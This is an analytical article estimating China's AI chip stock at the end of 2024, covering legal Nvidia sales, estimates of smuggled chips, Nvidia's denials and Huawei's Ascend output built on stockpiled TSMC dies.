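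Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia delivered about 589,000 A100s worldwide in the first nine months of 2022, and that Chinese customers bought 10 to 20 per cent of A100s before the controls. China would therefore have received 59,000 to 118,000 in that period. A count of 198,000 would be about a third of the world total, well above Epoch AI's own estimate of China's share.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the official Nvidia chips in China since 2022, about 400,000 H100e in total, supports the same conclusion. Subtracting the A800s, H800s and H20s leaves roughly 22,000 H100e, enough for about 70,000 A100s. This check is loose because the 400,000 is rounded and medians don't add up exactly, but the rounding error would have to be large to leave room for 198,000 A100s.

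So the higher count can be right only if it includes A100s from 2020 and 2021, which the published data do not cover. It may well be right if it does. Suppose, for illustration, that Nvidia delivered as many A100s in those two years as in the first nine months of 2022. China's 10 to 20 per cent of the combined total would then be 118,000 to 236,000 chips, a range that includes 198,000. However, some of the earliest chips would have been more than four years old by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years.

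The A100 is a weak chip by this measure, so the choice between 70,000 and 198,000 of them changes China's total by only about 40,000 H100e.

### What China had by the end of 2024

With the H20s cut off at December, and ChinaTalk's count for the A100, the legal Nvidia stock looks like this:

| Chip | Legally sold to China | Delivered by end of 2024 | Low–high | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 59,000–198,000 | 62,000 |
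| A800 | Late 2022–October 2023 | 121,000 | 93,000–158,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 2023 | 116,000 | 94,000–144,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | From February 2024 | 963,000 | 743,000–1,251,000 | 144,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.40 million** | | **361,000** |

For the A800, H800 and H20, the low end of each range is the sum of Epoch AI's low quarterly figures, and the high end is the sum of its high ones. This is reasonable because a wrong price for the H20 would affect every quarter of 2024 in the same direction. The A100 range runs from 10 per cent of 2022 deliveries to ChinaTalk's count. Adding the four ranges gives a total of about 250,000 to 440,000 H100e.

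ChinaTalk's own total for legal foreign chips is over 460,000 H100e, about 100,000 higher. About 80,000 of the difference is H20s from 2025, and nearly all the rest is AMD chips, which Epoch AI also dates to 2025. ChinaTalk gives a range of 395,000 to 570,000 and attributes the width mainly to the A100s. That is hard to reconcile with the numbers, because getting from 460,000 to 570,000 through A100s alone would take about 350,000 more of them, while Epoch AI's interval for the H20s alone spans more than 100,000 H100e.

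The H20 makes up 69 per cent of the chips in the table but only 40 per cent of the H100e. The H800, the best training chip that a Chinese company could buy legally in any quantity, makes up 8 per cent of the chips and 32 per cent of the H100e. The H20 counts for much more in inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20s delivered in 2024 were equal to about 1.15 million H100s.

Not all of these chips were running by the end of 2024. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its direct customer, which, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, can be a company that assembles servers. Assembly takes time, and installation in a data centre can take weeks or months more. If this took three months in total, the H20s sold in the last quarter of 2024 were not yet in use at the end of the year, and the working stock was closer to 310,000 H100e.

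### The 2023 stockpile

Chinese companies had only weeks of warning before the A100 ban, and in 2023 they bought chips as if the A800 might be banned too. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed orders worth $5 billion with Nvidia. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s to be delivered in 2023, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024.

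The October 2023 rules kept Nvidia from filling most of these orders. At the end of that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel up to $5 billion of Chinese orders. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, Nvidia delivered about 9,000 A800s and 20,000 H800s in the last three months of 2023, and none in 2024.

The cancelled $4 billion would have bought 400,000 A800s at $10,000 each, or about 126,000 H100e. If spent on H800s instead, it would have bought about 135,000 H100e. China actually received about 155,000 H100e of the two chips over the whole time they were on sale. An analyst who read the August report and counted the full $5 billion as chips in China would have nearly doubled their estimate of that part of the stock.

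Order reports can also undercount purchases. Epoch AI's counts imply that Chinese customers took delivery of about 93,000 A800s in 2023, close to the Financial Times's figure of 100,000. But the same data include about 116,000 H800s, worth about $3.4 billion, which the $1 billion for 2023 doesn't cover. Some went to buyers outside the four companies, and reporters may have missed some of the four companies' own orders.

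The companies described their reserves in the following month's earnings calls. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China because it had ordered H800s early, and that it had enough to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said its reserve would let it keep improving its Ernie model for the next one or two years. Alibaba was more pessimistic and dropped a plan to spin off its cloud business, citing the chip rules.

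These statements are useful, but executives speaking to investors a month after a ban want to sound prepared, and neither Lau nor Li said how many chips their company had. Training doesn't use up chips, so Li's estimate of "one or two years" refers to the time until competitors' newer models need more computing power than the old stock can supply. That point would come between late 2024 and late 2025. In December 2024 the H800s were still doing the job their owners had bought them for, but it was clear from the calls that Baidu expected them to become inadequate fairly soon.

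Chinese companies replaced the lost computing power, but at a much higher price. An H20 cost about $82,000 per H100e, compared with about $32,000 for an A800 and $30,000 for an H800. The H20s of 2024 provided slightly more H100e than the cancelled orders would have, for nearly $12 billion instead of $4 billion. They also had more memory bandwidth.

### Two H20 counts from 2024

At least two estimates of H20 volumes had been published by the end of 2024. In July, SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver more than 1 million. In November, the Chinese business magazine Caijing put the number at 700,000. The gap is about 45,000 H100e of computing power, roughly an eighth of China's legal Nvidia stock.

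Timing could explain most of the difference between the two estimates. SemiAnalysis made its forecast partway through the year, while Caijing's November figure may count only chips delivered by then. If so, the two estimates barely disagree, since Epoch AI's data show that Chinese customers had received about 637,000 H20s by the end of September and about 745,000 by the end of October.

A total of 700,000 H20s for all of 2024 looks too low. At $12,200 each, they would have brought in $8.5 billion, or 8 per cent of Nvidia's compute revenue for the financial year. Other products would then have to account for about $8.6 billion of the revenue billed to China, more than twice the rate in early 2025. If H20 revenue was instead $13.3 billion, each chip would have cost $19,000, well above the reported price of a card.

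The estimators may also have been counting at different stages. Someone who counts chips as the factory finishes them will get a higher number than someone who counts deliveries, because some chips never leave the warehouse. Nvidia's accounts for early 2025 include a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and supply commitments that the ban had left it unable to sell in China. (Dividing that by the selling price would not give the number of chips, since the charge reflects what Nvidia paid its suppliers.)

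Later figures support the higher estimate. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts put 2024 shipments at about 1 million H20s and revenue at over $12 billion. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also estimates that roughly a million Nvidia chips were legally delivered that year. It describes most of them as H800s and H20s, but the H800 was already banned, so nearly all must have been H20s. These sources probably aren't independent, because a million chips and $12 billion is close to what SemiAnalysis had forecast, and later writers may have repeated it. The $4.6 billion that Nvidia reported in May 2025 is better evidence because it came from the seller.

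In December 2024, nobody had that figure, Nvidia's revenue by headquarters, or Huang's worldwide totals, and Nvidia's published accounts stopped at the end of October. But an analyst could already have used the same method, because Nvidia was reporting its compute revenue and its sales to China, and the press had reported prices for all the main chips. Estimating the older chips as above, and using Caijing's H20 figure as the low case and SemiAnalysis's as the high one, would have given about 320,000 to 370,000 H100e.

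## How to estimate the number of smuggled chips

Analysts have to rely on press reports and, since 2025, a growing number of criminal cases to estimate the number of smuggled chips, because they have no company accounts to work from. The two main published estimates for 2024 have medians between about 100,000 and 160,000 H100e. Neither came out in 2024, and both depend heavily on one newspaper's count of sellers.

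### What was public in 2024

At the end of 2023, the best research available put smuggling at a very low level. In *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023), Grunewald and Aird expected the number of banned chips reaching China that year to be "in the hundreds", with a 95 per cent interval of 25 to 5,000. They thought a determined effort could bring in about 5,500 chips in 2025, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 25,000. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which Grunewald wrote with Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a slightly higher estimate, that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried.

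Both papers relied on evidence from before the October 2023 rules, when Chinese companies could still buy the H800 legally and had little reason to pay a smuggler for an H100. The rules banned the H800 too, which gave those companies a much stronger reason to buy smuggled chips.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising Nvidia chips in China, usually for delivery within weeks. According to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024), the quantities were too small for a tech giant but could meet the needs of a start-up or research institute. Many sellers had dozens of chips a month. If all 70 sold 24 to 50 a month, they would have sold 20,000 to 42,000 a year.

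A month later, the New York Times reported much larger deals. In *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, Swanson and Fu quoted a Shenzhen vendor whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another businessman showed them photos and a message about an April delivery of more than 2,000 Nvidia chips for $103 million. Swanson and Fu called the overall scale of the trade "unclear".

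The Times worked with C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade. Its researchers went through more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. Such documents are good evidence that the trade exists, but they are a poor measure of its size because a tender shows only what a buyer wanted. The Wire China notes that military tenders from 2019 to 2025 do not show whether the chips arrived. C4ADS (2026) searched the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes over a later six-month period and found only 56 restricted chips.

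Also in August, The Information reported that an appliance maker in eastern China had ordered 300 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,400 chips, for $120 million. Its reporter had interviewed eight smugglers, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). By then the press had reported a third large order, for 4,800 chips.

The year's highest estimate appeared in a September Financial Times article that Low (2024) reposted. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed that China had more than 100,000 H100s, because they were so widely available. Nvidia could never sell the H100 freely in China, so nearly all of them would have been smuggled. But H100s could be that easy to get whether the country had 50,000 or 200,000. A founder also said that the big companies avoided smuggled chips for compliance reasons, while smaller cloud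 providers were "less concerned".

Prices are also inconclusive evidence of how many chips were smuggled. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported quotes of $23,000 to $30,000 for an H100 in Shenzhen, close to what Nvidia's customers paid elsewhere. But the two large server orders cost about $50,000 per chip, roughly 50 per cent more than the per-chip cost of a complete H100 server in 2023. A low markup would suggest that smugglers were keeping up with demand, but that demand may have been quite small if the largest companies weren't buying.

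### Counting sellers

One way to get from these reports to a total is to count the sellers and multiply:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller per year ÷ share of the trade that passes through sellers reporters can find

Grunewald and Fist worked out the first part of this formula, and Epoch AI used their ranges for 2024 and added the last term. The number of sellers runs from 38 to 150, or roughly half to double the Journal's count. The volume per seller runs from 204 chips a year (17 a month) to 12,000 (1,000 a month). For ranges this wide, the sensible midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the low end times the high end. That gives about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each. Without rounding the inputs:

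- 75.5 × 1,565 = about 118,000 chips
- 118,000 ÷ 0.82 = about 144,000 chips

The 0.82 is Epoch AI's estimate of the share that passes through visible sellers. Chinese companies would have arranged the rest for themselves.

The number of sellers has decent support. Journal reporters spoke to 25 of the 70 sellers they counted, and the Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Some shops may have had nothing to sell, and some sellers may have run several shops, but the count seems unlikely to be off by more than a factor of two.

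The volume per seller is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist calculated from press reports that the average seller sold about 200 chips a year, but they used that average as the low end of their range. Using 200 as the average instead would give a total of only 15,000 chips.

Press reports give a reason to assume an average above 200 chips per seller. The three large orders they describe add up to 9,200 chips. If 75 sellers averaged 200 each, and three of them handled those orders, the other 72 sold only about 80 chips each in the whole year. That is hard to reconcile with a vendor whose customers buy 200 or 300 at a time. But reporters look for big deals and brokers have reason to exaggerate, so the higher average of 1,560 chips per seller is a judgement and could easily be several times too high.

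The estimate could also be too low, because the total depends on the mean number of chips per seller, and a few very large sellers pull that mean well above the midpoint. If volumes follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with 95 per cent of sellers between 204 and 12,000 chips, the mean is about 2,700. Seventy-five sellers whose volumes varied independently would then move around 200,000 chips, before any adjustment for hidden trade. Epoch AI's simulation falls between the two cases, because its sellers share good and bad years but also vary individually.

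Counting sales can overstate the number of smuggled chips. If a broker sells a chip to a shop and the shop sells it to a start-up, each seller reports a sale and the chip counts twice. Some of the A100s on the market may also have entered China legally before October 2022, so the count of legal purchases would already include them.

Uncertainty about volume per seller is also the main reason the final range is so wide. If all sellers' volumes rise and fall together, the three inputs combined give a 90 per cent interval of about 22,000 to 930,000 chips, a factor of 6.4 on either side of 144,000. Knowing the exact number of sellers would reduce that factor only to 5.6, while knowing the average volume per seller would reduce it to 2.1. Further research would therefore narrow the range more by finding out how many chips a typical seller moves than by finding more sellers.

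Grunewald and Fist tried a rough check of this kind by searching three Chinese websites for H100s and H200s. They found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

This figure is for chips on offer in December 2024, rather than sales over a year, and it is probably the least reliable of the figures near 100,000. Few sellers gave a quantity, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips. Grunewald and Fist treat the search mainly as evidence that the market exists.

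### Adding up known cases

The other way to a total starts from chips that someone has caught leaving the legal supply chain:

smuggled chips = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Epoch AI estimates that the reports are about 80 per cent accurate and cover about 25 per cent of smuggled chips. Each reported chip therefore implies 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2 smuggled ones.

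The uncertainty comes mainly from the 25 per cent detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles fraud more than the drug trade, because catching a repeat offender once exposes the earlier shipments. This argument is reasonable, but the analogy is loose, and Epoch AI gives a very wide range, which is 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Over the wider range, each known chip could represent one to eight smuggled chips.

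In December 2024, this method would have given a low estimate. The known cases came to about 9,200 chips from the three large orders, plus a few dozen A100s. Multiplying by 3.2 gives about 29,000 chips, about a quarter of the seller-count estimate for the same year.

Most of the gap probably comes from how little anyone had investigated by then. Grunewald and Fist found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly could not investigate inside China. If Epoch AI's current estimate for 2024 is right, only about 5 per cent of the smuggled chips had come to light by the end of the year. An analyst who assumed in December 2024 that 25 per cent had come to light would then have made an estimate that was far too low, for a reason that was hard to see at the time.

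### The published estimates for 2024

Grunewald and Fist published their estimate in June 2025 and Epoch AI published its own in April 2026. The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and all the figures come from Epoch AI's comparison:

| Estimate for 2024 | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |

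Grunewald and Fist, whose median is "around 140,000", allow a 20 per cent chance that cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia also acted as fronts for large shipments. They assume between one and ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips and sending at least 40 per cent of them to China. This allowance, which they use instead of dividing by the share of visible trade, lifts the median above 118,000 and raises the top of the range. They warn that they modelled how smuggling could succeed but not how it could fail, so their numbers may understate the difficulties.

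The estimated 140,000 smuggled chips are equivalent to fewer than 140,000 H100s, because Grunewald and Fist assumed that only about 67 per cent were from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. They assumed the rest were A100s, at about 0.32 H100e each. The average smuggled chip is then equivalent to 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.32 = 0.78 H100e. For 136,000 chips, this gives about 105,000 H100e, close to the 103,000 in the table. Treating every chip as an H100 inflates the estimate by about a third.

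The mix also explains much of the difference between the two estimates. Epoch AI's chip count is 24 per cent higher, but its H100e figure is 54 per cent higher, because it puts the Hopper share at about 83 per cent. That share would give roughly 149,000 H100e, not 159,000, so the simulated Hopper share may be slightly higher than the rounded figure. Nobody has good data on the mix. The large reported orders were for H100s, but A100s keep appearing in smaller cases.

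The two medians are not independent, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's ranges for its seller count, and ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from them. All of these estimates rely on the Journal's 70 distributors and the same guess about volume. Only Epoch AI's tally of known cases adds separate evidence.

Epoch AI's narrower interval is also partly an artefact of how it combines its two methods. For smuggling up to the end of 2025, the low end was 180,000 H100e based on known cases and 230,000 based on the seller count. The combined estimate has a low end of 290,000, higher than either, because the simulation averages a random draw from each method, so extreme values tend to cancel out. If both methods could be wrong in the same direction, the true uncertainty is larger.

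World supply gives a rough upper limit on how many chips could have been smuggled. Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by late 2025. Epoch AI's median for 2024 implies about 140,000 smuggled Hoppers, or 3.5 per cent of that total, which is easy to believe. The top of Grunewald and Fist's range implies more than 500,000 in that single year, or about 13 per cent of the total, which seems very unlikely.

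Two of Grunewald and Fist's supporting arguments are weaker than they look. They describe the press reports as "totaling tens to hundreds of thousands of chips", but the deals that reporters described total under 10,000, and the larger numbers come from the founder's guess or from extrapolation. They also treat the revenue that Nvidia billed to Singapore as exports to Singapore, and infer that many of those chips went to China, but most of that revenue was for goods that Nvidia shipped elsewhere.

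### Which later cases concern 2024

Since early 2025, authorities and reporters have uncovered much bigger operations. Epoch AI's list of known cases totals about 282,000 H100e, but two cases account for nearly 90% of that, and most of the chips in both moved after 2024.

In the larger case, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro in 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. The prosecutors alleged that most of the servers went to China, but traced only $510 million worth there, all in April and May 2025. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which launched in December 2024. So at most the other 40,000 or so could have reached China in 2024.

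The second case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that also rents chips to Chinese firms from data centres abroad. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some of the 50,000 missing chips may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's estimate of how many went to China ranges from none to all of them. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the missing chips were B200s, which leaves about 10,000 others that could date from 2024.

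The smaller cases are more relevant to 2024. In January 2025 Singapore arrested three men accused of misstating the final destination of $390 million worth of servers that had gone to Malaysia. Epoch AI lists two diversions of H100s, worth $140 million and $250 million, which add up to the same sum and involve about 15,600 chips in total. If the servers did continue to China, the Singapore case would be the largest known one that plausibly belongs to 2024.

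A Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the US Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The Wire China reports that the first deal was for 60 circuit boards, sold for $10.8 million and shipped in November 2024. If each board held eight H100s, that is 480 chips at $22,500 each. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China. At the same price, they would be worth about $40 million, so much of the $160 million may be for chips that never got there.

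Fortune (2025) describes another indictment, which covers 400 A100s sent to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped the next two shipments, which included H100s and H200s. Fortune (2026) reports that a New York marketing executive allegedly drafted a pitch to potential smuggling partners in March 2024. This fits press reports of an active market that spring but adds no chips to the count.

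The last column of this table gives the most that each case could add to 2024:

| Case | Total H100e | Most that could date from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 40,000 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 10,000 |
| Singapore servers | 15,600 | 15,600 |
| Three large orders in the 2024 press | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions (no date in Epoch AI's list) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
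| 400 A100s | 126 | 126 |
| **Total** | **280,000** | **78,000** |

Without Supermicro and Megaspeed, the last column adds up to about 28,000 H100e. Multiplying by 3.2 gives a 2024 total of about 90,000 H100e if those two cases contributed nothing that year, and about 250,000 if they contributed as much as they could. Epoch AI's estimate of 159,000 is between the two. The known cases therefore give some support to the seller count, which they could not have done in December 2024.

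Trade records from Southeast Asia have been much less useful for measuring scale. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, which would buy perhaps 450 chips at $30,000 each. The count includes only chips that the records mention explicitly, so it misses any that smugglers mislabelled.

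A reasonable estimate of the chips smuggled by the end of 2024 is 130,000 H100e, roughly midway between the two published medians, with a range of about 40,000 to 400,000. The few hundred or few thousand chips smuggled in 2023 are too few to change this estimate. Nvidia delivered about 144,000 H100e of H20s in 2024, so smuggling may have added nearly as much computing power that year as the legal trade did, mostly in chips far better suited to training. About a third of the smuggled computing power probably arrived in the last quarter, though this is based on Epoch AI's assumption that smuggling rose and fell with Nvidia's H100 production.

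An analyst in December 2024 had less evidence, but could still do the seller calculation using the Journal's count and the reported orders. With Grunewald and Fist's mix of chips, it gives about 90,000 H100e. Known cases accounted for less than 30,000. A reasonable estimate could be anywhere from the low tens of thousands to somewhat over 100,000, but no longer the "hundreds" of the 2023 study.

### Nvidia's denials

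Nvidia disputed the importance of smuggling. In August 2024 a spokesman told the Times that the company complied with all export controls and "cannot track products after they are sold". In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. He had made that claim for years, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

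The narrower of these claims has held up fairly well. Swanson and Fu found no evidence that Nvidia had directly supplied any of the banned chips on the Chinese market, and the allegations in the largest cases are still unproven. The deals that reporters had described in detail by December 2024 also came to a tiny fraction of Nvidia's output, so someone at the company who trusted only documented cases could honestly have called the trade small.

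The claim of "no evidence" went too far even then, given the orders that reporters had already documented. Outsiders could also learn very little from it, because a company that can't track its products would have little evidence of smuggling however much there was. Inspections didn't solve the tracking problem. The $120 million order was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff, but the chips still went to China a few weeks after reaching Malaysia.

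Huang changed his position at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, telling the committee's chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged this (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). His admission removes the most prominent denial that smuggling happens at all, but he gave no quantity or dates, so it is hardly a reason to change an estimate for 2024.

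## How to estimate Huawei's output of Ascend chips

Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes. The Ascend 910B appeared in Chinese servers without a formal launch, and *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (The Korea Times, October 2024) described both the chip's output and its manufacturer as undisclosed. Analysts have to work from leaks, teardowns of single chips and what they know about the supply of parts. The best available estimate for 2024 is about 450,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e, which is somewhat more computing power than the H20s that Nvidia delivered to China that year. A factory in Taiwan probably made most of the dies in Huawei's chips.

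### From wafer to finished chip

A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, prints many copies of a die on a round wafer of silicon. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips. China's most advanced is SMIC, in Shanghai. The 910B's die is a large 666 square millimetres, so only about 80 fit on a standard wafer, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 report from a Washington think tank. Defects ruin some of these dies. The yield is the share that work, so a yield of 20 per cent gives 16 good dies per wafer.

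A packaging plant then mounts the dies next to stacks of HBM. A 910B needs one die and 64 gigabytes of memory, or four of the 16-gigabyte stacks that Huawei mostly used. A 910C needs two dies and 128 gigabytes, or eight stacks. Packaging also ruins some chips, and industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived it.

Output therefore depends on whichever input runs out first:

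finished chips = smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip; memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip; chips the packaging lines can handle) × share that survive packaging

Suppose Huawei has a million good dies and two million memory stacks for making 910Cs. The dies would be enough for 500,000 chips but the memory for only 250,000, and after packaging losses about 190,000 would work. Another million dies would not raise output, because there would be no memory to go with them. An estimate based on a single input, such as SMIC's wafer capacity, is therefore an upper limit at best.

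### The counts for 2024

At least five organisations have published a figure for 2024. The Financial Times reported 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). Caijing, the magazine that counted 700,000 H20s, put Huawei's chips at 300,000. Epoch AI cites the Chinese technology site 36Kr for about 400,000 910Bs and the brokerage Bernstein for 450,000. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gives the highest figure, 507,000 chips shipped, of which roughly 50,000 were 910Cs.

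The last column below uses factors of 0.34 for the 910B and 0.77 for the 910C, and treats all of Caijing's chips as 910Bs:

| Estimate | Published | Chips in 2024 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | February 2025 | 200,000 | 68,000 |
| Caijing | November 2024 | 300,000 | 102,000 |
| 36Kr | Undated in Epoch AI's list | 400,000 | 136,000 |
| Bernstein | Undated in Epoch AI's list | 450,000 | 153,000 |
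| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 507,000 | 194,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs. Its simulation converts these to 180,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 130,000 to 240,000. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about the chips' speed. Published speeds for versions of the 910B differ by more than 40 per cent, so 400,000 of them could equal anywhere from 113,000 to 162,000 H100e.

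The interval's lower bound is probably too high, because it leaves out the Financial Times and Caijing figures. Epoch AI treats the Financial Times figure as an outlier. It may be one, but the three higher counts are weaker evidence against it if the analysts spoke to the same people in the supply chain. The Financial Times article was mainly about yields at SMIC, so its sources may have been counting only the chips that SMIC made, in which case the two sets of numbers would not conflict. A range of about 100,000 to 240,000 H100e seems safer, with 180,000 still the best single estimate.

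These figures each cover a single year. The stock at the end of 2024 also included some chips from earlier years, but probably not many. The 910B first appeared in servers in 2022, and the known orders from 2023 were small. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) mentions a Baidu order for just over 1,000 chips.

### The Commerce Department's 200,000

The US Commerce Department also has a figure of 200,000, which is easy to confuse with the Financial Times's but is for 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave it to a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025. In the wording that Colaco quotes, Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Kessler was forecasting the most Huawei could make that year, so his figure is not direct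 evidence of its output in 2024.

Even for 2025, Kessler's figure of 200,000 looks very low. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 Ascends that year and called his number "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. That would explain the word "capacity", since dies Huawei had already stockpiled wouldn't count toward what it could produce. But Kessler was also answering lawmakers who worried that the controls weren't working, and a low number helped to answer that worry.

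Years get mixed up elsewhere too. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The SemiAnalysis report, by Patel and colleagues, gives a similar range of 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026 and only for chips that use exclusively Chinese memory.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Until October 2024, the usual view was that SMIC made the 910B, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. Then TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a TSMC die in one. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US government in early October, according to The Japan Times (2024). The news came out on 22 October.

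TSMC's factories use American technology, so US rules apply to them, and since 2020 TSMC has needed a licence to make chips for Huawei. TSMC told Bloomberg that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said that it had produced nothing through TSMC since the 2020 rules. Oddly, it also said that it had "never launched the 910B chip".

Several explanations were possible at that point. The die could have been old stock, since Huawei had stockpiled TSMC chips before the 2020 cut-off and sold a laptop containing one as late as 2023. heise online's *Surprise* listed two other explanations: either TSMC was still making chips for Huawei, directly or through a third party, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected. Tom's Hardware doubted that an intermediary could get such a complicated product past TSMC.

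Within a week, Reuters reported that the third party was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC had by then stopped shipments to a customer. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), citing industry sources, explained how such orders worked. A proxy bought the silicon from TSMC and shipped it to China, where other companies separated the dies and packaged them into AI processors. TSMC would then never have seen the finished product, which answers Tom's Hardware's objection. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect dealings with Huawei. The US blacklisted it in January 2025, according to Verdict, and in the same month the Commerce Department restricted advanced foundry orders to an approved list of designers.

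Nobody had published a count of the dies by the end of 2024. Government officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them. In April 2025, Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* quoted a count of nearly 3 million from Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. Heim counted chips that matched Sophgo's design and had "likely" reached Huawei, so his number depends on an assumption about where they went. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million.

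Reuters's sources expected a penalty of $1 billion or more. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of that size implies sales of at least $500 million. Epoch AI uses the same figure for Huawei's purchases through Sophgo.

TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's 910B in 2024. A later teardown of the 910C, Huawei's best chip, also found a TSMC die, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck. TSMC said it was the same die as in October 2024, not a newer one, which is what one would expect if Huawei was using up a stockpile.

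### How much of the store was left

The chips of 2024 account for only about a quarter of even the smaller count:

- 400,000 910Bs × 1 die = 400,000 dies
- 50,000 910Cs × 2 dies = 100,000 dies
- total = 500,000 dies

If a quarter of the 910Cs were lost in packaging, the total rises to about 533,000 dies. If TSMC made all of them, Huawei still had about 1.5 million TSMC dies left if it started with 2 million, or 2.4 million if it started with 2.9 million. If SMIC made some of them, Huawei had more TSMC dies left.

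Those remaining dies were enough for roughly 560,000 to 900,000 working 910Cs, or 430,000 to 690,000 H100e. That is two to four times the computing power of all the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024. The dies don't belong in a count of China's chips at the end of 2024, because a die can't compute anything without memory and packaging. But they explain how Huawei's output could grow so fast in 2025.

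The same arithmetic can be used to check how much SMIC contributed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025. These contain 1.4 million dies, or 1.8 million with packaging losses, which brings the total for 2024 and 2025 to between 1.9 and 2.3 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million dies would cover that total without any from SMIC, while a stockpile of 2 million might fall slightly short.

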